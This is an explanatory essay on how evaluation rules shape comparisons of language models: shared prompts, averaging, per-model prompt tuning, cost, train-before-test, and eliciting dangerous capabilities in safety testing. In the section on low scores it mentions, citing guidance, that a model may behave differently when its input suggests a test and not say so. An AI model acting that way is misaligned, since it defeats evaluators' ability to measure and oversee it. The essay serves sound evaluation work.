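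| Equal training | s(m′, p₁), where m′ is m after training on a shared set of practice questions | Unknown | Unknown |

### The same prompt for both

When both models get the standard prompt, A wins by ten points. This result shows how they perform under one stated set of conditions. The best argument for this rule, and the one behind HELM, is that nobody can attribute the difference to unequal work on the prompts. The test also takes little effort and is easy for others to repeat.

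*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models for bias, ran every model at a temperature of 1.0, although earlier work recommended 1.3 for medium and large ones. The paper therefore presents its results as behaviour under shared conditions, and it is unusually clear that model-specific prompts or settings might change them.

The rule favours whichever model the prompt happens to suit. If prompt 3 had been the standard one, B would have won by eight points.

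Google reported that Gemini Pro, the second-largest of its first Gemini models, was comparable to GPT-3.5, but it did not release the exact details of its tests or the model's answers. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) checked Google's results by running Gemini Pro, two OpenAI models and the open model Mixtral with identical prompts and scoring. Gemini Pro scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo on every English-language test. The gap was usually a few points (76.4% against 78.0% on GSM8K, for example), but it was 15 points on the programming test HumanEval.

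On MMLU they used two prompts, each identical for all four models, and the prompts gave different rankings:

| Model | Direct answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| Mixtral | 68.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 65.2% | 62.1% |

Mixtral came second with one prompt and last with the other. Formatting may explain part of the drop, because the scoring program recorded "C" whenever it could not find an answer in a reply that included reasoning.

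Even identical conditions involve choices that affect one model more than another. Gemini Pro's default safety filter blocked some questions, and Akter and colleagues turned it off. With the filter on, Gemini Pro answered only 28% of MMLU's questions on human sexuality. Turning it off makes sense in a comparison of what models know, but a customer who kept the default settings would have got the filtered version.

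### The average over many prompts

Averaging over prompts estimates how well a model does with a typical prompt, and it favours models that do about equally well with all of them. The main argument for averaging is that one unusually good or bad prompt can't decide the result. Model A wins again on this measure, by 70 to 68.

An evaluator still has to choose the prompts and how much weight to give each one. B averages 63 on the first two prompts and scores 78 on the third. If prompt 3 has weight w, B's average is 63 + 15w, which exceeds 70 when w is above 47%. A plain average gives each of the three prompts a weight of 33%, which is right only if people use them equally often.

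It also matters whether the prompts ask for the same thing. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares models on 16 versions of each test, combining four wordings of the instruction with four orders of the options. It averages the gap between two models over all 16, because wording and order shouldn't matter. But it reports results with no exemplars and with two exemplars separately, because exemplars give a model extra help. By the same logic, prompt 3 should be left out of the average, because it asks for reasoning and the others don't. The evaluator would then report separately that A leads by 70 to 63 without a request for reasoning and that B leads by 78 to 70 with one.

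An average hides how much a model's scores vary between prompts, so some evaluators also report the variation. *CreditAudit* (2026) runs models with a set of ordinary system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question), such as "be concise" or "be cautious and verify", and treats the variation as a second measure of quality. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed a combined score, the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − average), which *Evalita-LLM* (2025) uses in a benchmark for Italian. They recommend it for choosing a model for a chatbot or a platform with many uses, where a model needs both a high best score and steady results. A and B are practically tied on this score, with 0.70 × 1 = 0.700 for A and 0.78 × 0.90 = 0.702 for B.

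Averaging a model's scores is different from averaging its answers. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had six models rate items on a numerical scale with 58 prompts. For every model except Gemma 3, averaging the 58 ratings of each item gave closer agreement with the reference ratings than any single prompt did. The average of 58 accuracy scores, however, can't be higher than the best of them. Averaging answers is a way of using the model, much like taking a vote, and here it took 58 queries per item instead of one.

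### The best prompt for each model

If an evaluator searches for a good prompt for each model, using the same optimiser and budget, the comparison shows how well each model does with a prompt tuned to it. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have separate reasons to look for a model's best performance. In this comparison, B wins by 78 to 70. This method favours models whose scores vary more from prompt to prompt, because a search can raise their scores more, and models that happen to suit the optimiser.

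The best argument for this rule comes from older research on neural networks, where unequal tuning repeatedly made new designs look better than they were. *Running Fast Standing Still* lists several cases. The LSTM, a 1997 design for processing text, beat newer designs at language modelling once researchers adjusted its settings properly. A 2018 study found that the original version of the generative adversarial network, which produces images, did as well as its successors when researchers used more computation to search for good settings.

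"The same budget" can mean the same number of trials, such as 16 per model, or the same spending, such as $50 per model. If one model is more expensive to run, 16 trials cost more on that model and $50 buys fewer of them. Aali and colleagues warn that rewarding optimised prompts could encourage developers to game leaderboards. To prevent this, they suggest that evaluators standardise the kinds of prompt allowed, report how much they searched for better prompts, or summarise results over several prompts.

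### The developer's recommended settings

An evaluator can instead let each developer say how to run its model. The result shows how the model performs when used as its developer intends. Developers usually know their models better than outsiders do, and a customer who follows the documentation will use the same settings. The rule also prevents accidents, such as running a model at a temperature it handles badly. However, nobody limits how long developers search for a good prompt, so B's developer would presumably have found prompt 3, and the rule favours developers who put the most work into a particular benchmark.

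As a compromise, Akter and colleagues asked the Gemini team for advice but used its recommended prompts only where they were better for all the models. An evaluator who followed this policy would reject prompt 3 because it does not help A. A would then win with the standard prompt.

Independent testers mostly standardise prompts and marking but leave some other settings to developers, as Artificial Analysis does with temperature and reply length. Epoch AI gives every model the same prompt, with no system prompt, and uses the default temperature of each company's service. It gives no credit for a reply without "Answer:" and a letter. As a result, the open model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%.

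### Do developers' own scores hold up?

For simple question-and-answer tests, developers' scores have mostly been close to independent ones. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with the results of its own runs:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
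| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the models rank in the same order in both columns. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral endorsed. On average, the other seven developers reported scores 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's.

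The check could have missed moderate exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors, of two to three points, mostly reflect which 198 questions happen to be in the test. The developers used the same questions, so that part of the error largely cancels in the difference between the two scores. The margin of error for that difference is therefore smaller than the one Epoch AI used, and Epoch AI could have mistaken a real gap of three or four points for chance.

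In one case with a larger gap, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 percentage points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't say which ones, because companies often don't publish their prompts or temperatures.

Agent tests leave much more room for such differences, since the scaffold alone can change a score by many points. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models with scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, objected to reading these scores as a ranking. They came from separate tests. The conditions sometimes differed a great deal,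 and the companies had only partly disclosed them.

The companies' comparison tables also combined scores from different sources. For example, Google took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard and Claude Opus 5's score on a computer-use test from Anthropic's announcement the same week. Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores if the test conditions match. The comparison becomes unfair when a company tests its own new model with the latest scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, then compares the result with older scores that rivals got with less effort.

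AutomationBench shows how badly this can mislead:

| Model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Anthropic's and Meta's figures each put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a reader who compared Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 points better.

### Equal cost

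The equal-cost rule compares the best results two models can produce for the same money, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. It favours cheap models. With a limit of one cent per question, B can't use prompt 3, and A wins by 70 to 66.

At four cents B can use prompt 3, but an equal-cost comparison must also allow A four cents instead of one. A could then answer each question four times and take a vote, which might raise its score. If its score rose above 78, A would still win.

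A buyer without a fixed limit can work out whether the extra accuracy is worth the price. If a correct answer is worth v cents and a wrong one is worth nothing, the average profit per question is

v · s(m, p) − c(m, p)

with the score written as a fraction. That is 0.70v − 1 for A and 0.78v − 4 for B with prompt 3. B gives the higher profit when 0.08v is more than 3, so when a correct answer is worth more than 37.5 cents.

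*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests 14 models with one shared scaffold and reports both scores and costs. An agent has to help a simulated patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker. It passes only if it gets every required result without breaking a rule, such as the one against sharing medical records without permission. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 tied for first place at 52.5%, but Opus 5 cost $5.46 per case and Grok 4.6 cost $2.25. Opus 5 ran at its maximum effort setting and Grok 4.6 at "high", so the cost gap might be smaller if both had used the same level of effort.

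Cost per success can make a weak model look too attractive because it ignores the harm done by failures. GPT-5.6 Luna passed only 36.9% of the time, but at $0.20 per case it cost $0.54 per success. If each failure does h dollars of harm, a model with cost c per case and success rate s has an average total cost of c + (1 − s)h per case, which is 2.25 + 0.475h for Grok 4.6 and 0.20 + 0.631h for Luna. Grok 4.6 is the better choice when a failure costs more than about $13, and sending a patient's records to the wrong place could easily cost more than that. The $13 figure is rough because the test has only 47 cases and Vasudevan and colleagues could not reliably separate the top six models.

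Price is a more useful measure for buyers than for researchers. A company can cut its price without changing the model, so a researcher who wants to know which model uses computation more efficiently has to measure the computation.

### Equal training before the test

A model can also do well because its training included many questions similar to those on the test. Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls this "training on the test task". For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, and the model would then do better on any multiple-choice test. This is different from cheating, in which the model is trained on the test questions themselves.

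*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect in 56 base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a chatbot. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then gave every model the same further training on multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which could be chance.

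They also tested this explanation by taking only older models and training one copy of each on the task. The trained copies led the untrained ones by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. When both groups then got the same additional training, this lead disappeared too.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this into a general method:

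1. Choose a benchmark that has separate training questions, and set some of them aside for validation.
2. Train a copy of every model on the same training questions. Zhang and colleagues went through them five times and used a method that adjusts only a small set of parameters.
3. Repeat the training at three learning rates, which control how far each step changes the model, and keep the version that does best on the validation questions.
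4. Test that version on the test questions and rank the models.
5. Start again from the original models for the next benchmark.

Training each of 61 open models for each of 24 benchmarks produced 1,464 trained models. Without the training, the average Kendall's tau between the rankings on two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning about 76% of pairs of models were in the same order on both. With the training it was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without documents, had agreed least with the others, and its average tau with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had agreed only moderately before the training, with a tau of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

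The rule compares how well models do after the same preparation, which Zhang and colleagues call their potential. The rule favours models that have had little practice at the task. If B did badly with the standard prompt only because the format was unfamiliar, equal training might put it ahead of A, but the three scores can't show whether it would. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) compares ordinary testing to an exam for which some students happen to have covered the right material.

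Better agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models are usually better at most things, so size may explain much of the ranking once all the models have had equal practice. Agreement could be lower among models of similar size, which are the ones people most often need to compare. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks for problems such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve with training. However, how well the base models predicted ordinary text before the training agreed closely with the rankings afterwards (an average tau of 0.78), so the training itself is unlikely to have created the order.

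#### Does equal training discourage developers from training for the test?

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) use game theory in *Leaderboard Incentives* to argue that it does. Suppose A is the better model, first place is worth $10 million, and B's developer can overtake A by spending $2 million on practice for the test. B's developer spends the money, but A's developer then does a little practice too and retakes the lead. B's developer is now wasting its money and would do better to stop. Once it stops, A's developer has no reason to continue either, and then B's developer can gain by starting again. There is therefore no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that neither developer would want to change alone.

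If the evaluator trains every model first, no easy improvements remain. Overtaking A might then take more training than first place is worth, so neither developer tries, and the better model ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove this under certain conditions, including that each further step of training brings a smaller gain. In their case study, after the evaluator had trained each model for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. But the models were five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Two leading models from rival companies would be much closer in ability, so changing their order would take less training.

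#### A version without training questions

Many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and using questions from elsewhere can distort the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on four sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy on 500 problems sampled from MATH varied by more than 16% depending on the training set.

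The alternative uses reinforcement learning and only one question with a known answer. The model first attempts that question many times and gets a reward for correct replies, which teaches it the format. It then practises on the test questions themselves, without the answers. It replies to each question 32 times, and the program rewards replies that match its most common answer. The choice of the first question changed accuracy by less than 1%.

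With this method, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. For one small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took about two hours, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary testing and over ten hours for training on a large set of practice problems.

Both stages are necessary on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a test of medical diagnosis, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its replies agreed almost perfectly, so it got nearly the full reward, but its accuracy was 25%. The method doesn't suit programming, because agreement between programs is a poor sign that they are correct.

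Wang and Heckel also conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity. Versions of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training had led the original by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after every version went through the new procedure. That conclusion may be too strong. The scores behind the 27-point lead came from earlier papers, so some of the gap could reflect different test conditions. Rewarding a model for its most common answer may also do more than teach the format, since that answer is often more accurate than a single reply. One type of model, trained on worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

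#### Why it doesn't work for every closed model

Only the developer can train a closed model directly. Some companies offer training as a service, but others don't, or make it difficult. The company may also decide how the training works, so an outsider can't be sure that two models got the same treatment. The reinforcement learning version is even harder to run through such a service, because the evaluator has to supply the reward for each reply. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers and hope that this kind of test will encourage them to allow training. Until they do, the rule leaves out many of the models people most want to compare.

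### Do rankings carry over better than scores?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), an essay about his book, Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. His evidence comes from image recognition, where models' accuracy changed a lot from one dataset to another but their ranking mostly stayed the same. This held even on ImageNot, a dataset that researchers designed to be as different as possible from ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s.

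If this were equally true of language models, the choice between fairness rules would matter less, because most would produce the same ranking. Some results are consistent with this. The eight models in Epoch AI's check kept their order although their scores shifted. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 led under both companies' conditions, although scores were about twice as high under Meta's.

But the image models had all trained on the same data before each test, while language models have had very different training. That is probably why the average tau between language benchmarks was only 0.52 until Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the task. Hardt makes a similar point in the essay and adds that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. When language models are tested in the ordinary way, a change of conditions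 often reorders close competitors but usually doesn't overturn a clear lead.

### Which rule for which decision?

A buyer should compare models under the conditions in which they will use them. A company that will build one fixed prompt into its software should use its own examples to find the best prompt for each model, check the results on fresh examples, and then compare costs. It should choose B if a correct answer is worth more than 37.5 cents, and A otherwise. If employees will write their own prompts, the average over realistic prompts is a better guide, and it favours A. A buyer with no time for testing can rely on results from the developers' recommended settings if an independent tester ran the models. A company that plans to train the model on its own data should look for results after equal training, because the best model before training may not be the best afterwards.

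Tracking progress over time requires the same prompt every year, since a change in the prompt could look like a change in the models. An old prompt may eventually stop suiting new models, as limiting answers to one letter does with models that reason. The evaluator then has to retest some of the old models with the new prompt to connect the two series of scores. It also helps to decide which kind of progress matters. The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K was a real advantage for anyone who wanted math problems solved without further training. But equal training removed the lead, so it was not evidence that developers had learned to get more ability out of the same computation.

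Researchers who study how models work need to hold everything constant except the cause they are testing. To find out whether a new training method improves reasoning, they should train all the models equally for the test first, so that familiarity with it can't explain the result. For a question about what models remember, one closed-book prompt in many wordings is more suitable. In either case, they should publish the score and cost for each prompt as well as the average. A reader can use the scores and costs of A and B to work out which wins under every rule except equal training.

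## Do published evaluations understate what models can do?

A low score shows that a model failed under one set of conditions, but it doesn't prove that the model can't do the task. GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics, for example, fell from 76% to 10% because of a worse prompt.

A score on fresh questions is roughly a lower bound on what the model could do with the best prompt and tools. An underestimate usually does limited harm, such as leading a company to buy the wrong model. It matters far more when a developer runs a test to show that a model is not dangerous, because showing this requires an upper bound on the model's abilities, which a test can't provide directly.

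### Ruling out a dangerous ability

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests models for dangerous abilities. The company picks tasks that represent the abilities someone would need to cause severe harm, for example by attacking critical infrastructure, and decides what score would indicate that such misuse is possible. If a model scores below that level, the company concludes that the model lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards against that misuse. A poor prompt could therefore lower a dangerous model's score enough that a developer releases it without those safeguards.

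Shah and colleagues call it naive to conclude that outsiders can't get a model to do harm because the company's own testers couldn't, since a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work or a looser version that is easier to get past. A test for a dangerous ability needs some margin too. Testers could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, give it better tools than most outsiders have, or require safeguards at a score well below the one they consider dangerous.

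Simple arithmetic shows how much effort can matter. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt. If testers give it 50 such tasks and one attempt at each, the chance that they see no successes at all is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so they will probably report a score of zero. A bad actor who makes 100 independent attempts at one task will succeed at least once with probability

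1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

provided that they can recognise the attempt that worked. Zero successes on 50 tasks is in fact consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any success rate up to about 6%.

Testers can make up for a lack of attempts by running more, but it is harder to know when they have tried enough prompts and tools. They can reasonably keep improving the set-up until several rounds in a row add nothing. That is decent evidence that more rounds of the same kind won't help, but a different kind of change still might. For example, Python tools greatly raised Claude Fable 5's score on document tasks, and rewording the prompt would not have revealed that improvement. Testers can conclude only that the model couldn't do the task with the tools, methods and effort they tried. The same model may later succeed with better tools.

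Some low scores have causes other than the wording of the prompt, and NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies, lists several in its guidance. A model may refuse a question it could have answered. The company that runs the model may have compressed it to save money or set it up incorrectly. A model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and its reply may not mention the test. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators read the transcripts of failed attempts, record whether safeguards were on, and check a few results against published scores before running the whole test.

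### What official guidance asks for

NAAIMES treats elicitation as a series of experiments. Evaluators change the prompt, format or reasoning effort, and record what they changed, why, and how the score changed. They should also record the settings they rejected, so that others can judge whether the final set-up was a fair test.

The guidance recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups:

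- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished tuning

NAAIMES calls tuning a prompt on the final test questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation, because the prompt that scores best on them does so partly by luck.

These percentages would work badly on a short test. Keeping a quarter of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions for the final score would leave about 50 and double the standard error, from about three percentage points to six. NAAIMES presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions usually matters more than the percentage. An evaluator could instead tune the prompt on similar questions from another source and use all 198 GPQA Diamond questions for the final score, though the prompt might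 then suit the test less well.

NAAIMES defines the aim of elicitation as measuring a model's abilities at the level that the evaluation's purpose requires, so elicitation doesn't always mean looking for the highest possible score. A test for a dangerous ability may call for an extensive search for that score, while a test of a customer-service model should use prompts and tasks like those the model will be used with.

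The NIST draft that this guidance draws on, AI 800-2, calls elicitation "performance optimization". NIST published it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NAAIMES finished its own guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and that guidance still cited the initial draft.

The draft offers voluntary advice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a test as comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimisation. The draft also covers sensitivity to prompts and recommends that evaluators document their settings and qualify their claims. It notes that high-stakes risk assessments may examine best-case or worst-case behaviour instead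 of the average.

According to NAAIMES's summary, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the score must reflect the model's ability and not a fault in the test, it must hold in real conditions, and others must be able to get the same result. A safety test would have trouble demonstrating external validity if any determined user could write a better prompt than the one tested.

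Another way to test for danger is to measure how much a model helps people. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with only the resources they would otherwise have, such as an internet search. The result reflects the participants' own efforts to get good answers from the model, although they may be less skilled or persistent than a real attacker. NIST has a separate draft on evaluating uplift open for comment until 22 February 2027.

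### How far behind are published studies?

Academic studies can also understate what AI can do simply because they often test old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched a database of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They used a language model to extract, from each title and abstract, which models the paper tested and what it concluded. The language model also read the full text of about a quarter of the papers.

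They measured each model's ability with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they calculated

gap = (index of the best model available on the test date) − (index of the best model in the paper)

The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by about four points a year. If papers that mention only "ChatGPT" are taken to have used GPT-3.5, as in the audit, the best model in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 was GPT-3.5 or older. Counting some of the "ChatGPT" papers as using newer models, based on their dates, lowers the overall median gap to 9.01 points.

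The size of the gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, and most papers don't give that date. Where it was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points, because the best model available a year before publication was weaker. When they assumed no delay, it rose to 14.84 points.

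Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and whose models had an index score, the median gap behind the best available model was only 3.52 points, and at least a quarter tested a model as good as the best available. This median doesn't depend on guessed dates, but the papers used to calculate it are not typical. For example, 28% of medical papers with full text gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers. There is strong evidence that the typical study tests a model behind the best one available, but the audit can't establish how far behind.

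Another of the audit's figures depends on a one-day difference in a release date. In 4,014 papers, the researchers tested a model when a better one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. In 2,588 of these papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the better one was GPT-4, and the audit's release dates for them are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's stated release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it puts the pair outside the 90-day limit and lowers the median to 8.54.

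#### What the gap leaves out

The index rates models, so the gap doesn't reflect how a study prompted them. A study that gives the best available model a terrible prompt has a gap of zero, while one that carefully tunes its prompt for a small, cheap model may have a gap of 15. The median gap of 10.45 points therefore reflects the use of older or smaller models and isn't evidence of bad prompting. It also can't be converted into accuracy, because a model ten points higher on the index might do much better on a particular medical test or no better at all.

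For prompts and other settings, Gringras and Salahshoor could measure only what papers disclosed:

| Detail | Share of full-text papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that can reason | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.2% |

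Of the 524 papers in the second row, 111 stated whether reasoning was on. When a paper leaves out such details, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a restrictive set-up, though the omission doesn't mean that the test was poor.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in gaps between papers with negative conclusions about AI and papers with positive ones. If old models were producing many of the negative findings, the negative papers would be expected to have larger gaps. After they adjusted for field, year and journal, negative papers had gaps 0.29 points smaller than positive ones, with a confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Some negative results would surely change with a newer model, but the audit doesn't show how many, because it didn't repeat any of the experiments.

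The clearer problem is how researchers word their conclusions. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general instead of the models in the study. For example, a study might conclude that "AI cannot diagnose patients" when it found only that GPT-4o mini missed a third of the diagnoses tested without reasoning or web search. The narrower finding will still be true in ten years, but readers may go on citing the general claim long after better models are available.

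Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers that had three problems: a gap of at least 12 points, limited or undisclosed settings, and a general claim about AI without a human comparison. In fields where readers would expect such a comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. The figure rises to 36.8% if the third problem requires only a general claim or the lack of a human comparison, not both.

### Can you multiply the losses together?

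A rough estimate of the total understatement can be made by multiplying the shares of a model's potential score that remain after each of a study's choices, such as using a weaker model, turning off reasoning and providing no tools. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine losses, which together leave 12.3% of it, for a final score of about 9.9%.

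That figure is unsafe to use as an estimate. Only three of the nine losses come from direct comparisons on the benchmark, and the rest are estimates based on the closest published results. Four of the losses also involve a change of model:

| Loss | Share of the score kept | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4 |
| Model tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet |
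| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o |

These four losses alone leave 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.53 × 0.69 ≈ 0.29 of the original score, which reduces it to about 23%. Some of that fall comes from replacing Opus 4.6 with progressively weaker models, but the calculation attributes most of it to reasoning, scaffolds and tools. The comparison for tools doesn't remove any tools, since both models used the same scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor point out these problems and present the calculation only as an illustration.

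Better measurements wouldn't solve the problem, because losses can overlap. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems when it has both reasoning and a code interpreter, and 60 when only one is missing. Each loss leaves 75% of the score, so multiplying predicts 80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 45 problems when both are missing.

The true number could be higher or lower. If the same 20 problems need both reasoning and code, the model will still solve 60. If 20 problems need reasoning and a different 20 need code, it will solve 40. But some of the remaining 40 might be solvable either by writing out the steps or by running a program, and the model would fail those only when both methods were removed. If there are 30 such problems, it will solve only ten.

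Small errors in estimating each factor also compound when the factors are multiplied. If nine factors each reduce a score to 95% of its previous value, 63% of the original score remains, compared with 39% if each reduces it to 90%. Few of the published comparisons are precise enough to distinguish 95% from 90%. To find out how much a restrictive set-up lowers a score, researchers need to run the same model on the same questions with and without the restrictions.

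### When tuning gives too high a score

Heavy elicitation can instead overstate the ability that ordinary users see. Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU, for example, was six points higher than its score with a single reply. Most people won't write a page of instructions, test them on hundreds of questions or build a scaffold before asking a model for help with an everyday task.

The difference between what a model can do and what it does dependably is especially large for agents. Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. In five attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability

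1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998

but succeeds every time with probability

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The first number matters to a bad actor who can throw away failed attempts, while the second matters to a company that runs the agent five times a day without checking its work. If the company saw only the first number, the agent would look almost perfect.

The Princeton University researchers give reasons to expect this problem to last. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only slightly. They measured reliability by whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, handles changes in wording, and predicts when it is likely to fail. They ran each task five times and urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also suggested that reports distinguish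 between AI that assists a person and AI that works alone, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist but not to work alone.

Overstating a dangerous ability also does harm. The safeguards that Shah and colleagues describe include limiting a model to approved users, which would shut out people with legitimate uses for it. But this is usually a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous model without protection, so safety testers have good reason to search harder than other evaluators for a model's best performance. It is misleading, though, to present a score from that search as what a customer will get. Publishing the score with ordinary settings next to the tuned one would prevent this, and readers could see from the difference how much the higher score depends on tuning.

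### What should a paper disclose?

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, which they have published as version 1.2 and opened to comments. It is meant for studies that take an existing model and test it on a practical task, a common kind of study that most medical checklists don't cover. The details that they consider essential include:

- the exact version of the model
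- the date of the test
- whether reasoning was on, and at what effort
- which tools the model could use
- the scaffold, if there was one
- the prompting strategy
- sampling settings such as temperature

They want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to require disclosure from grantees. They also want funders to pay for access to current models, which would address the use of old models more directly than any reporting rule.

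Researchers already report the details that are easiest to give. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers from leading journals, in which 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% said whether the model had web access. A checklist can get researchers to report such details, but they could complete every item and still have used a bad prompt.

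The disclosure below is for an imaginary closed-book, single-pass test. It includes the details above and information about scoring and tuning that NAAIMES recommends recording.

> On 9 November 2026, Model X (version 2026-10-15) correctly answered 412 of 500 multiple-choice questions about drug interactions, or 82.4% (95% confidence interval: 79.1% to 85.7%). The questions have been public since March 2026, so some may have been in the model's training data. Each had four options, which we shuffled once and kept in that order. We used the developer's own paid service with its default safeguards and temperature (1.0), and added no system prompt. The model had no search, documents, code interpreter or other tools, and we used no agent scaffold. We sent each question in a separate request and allowed one reply, with no feedback or retries. Reasoning mode was set to "medium", and no reply reached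 the limit of 16,000 tokens, including reasoning. Before each question and its lettered options, we wrote: "Answer the question below. End your reply with 'Answer:' and one letter." We gave no solved examples. We chose this wording from three drafts, using Model X's scores on 40 other questions, and did not change it after seeing the test results. A program took the letter after the last "Answer:" in each reply. Six replies, including two refusals, had no letter, and we counted them as wrong. We checked 50 other replies by hand and found no marking errors. The result applies only to this version and these settings, and we did not test the model with search or at a higher reasoning setting. We have published all prompts, replies and scoring code with this paper.

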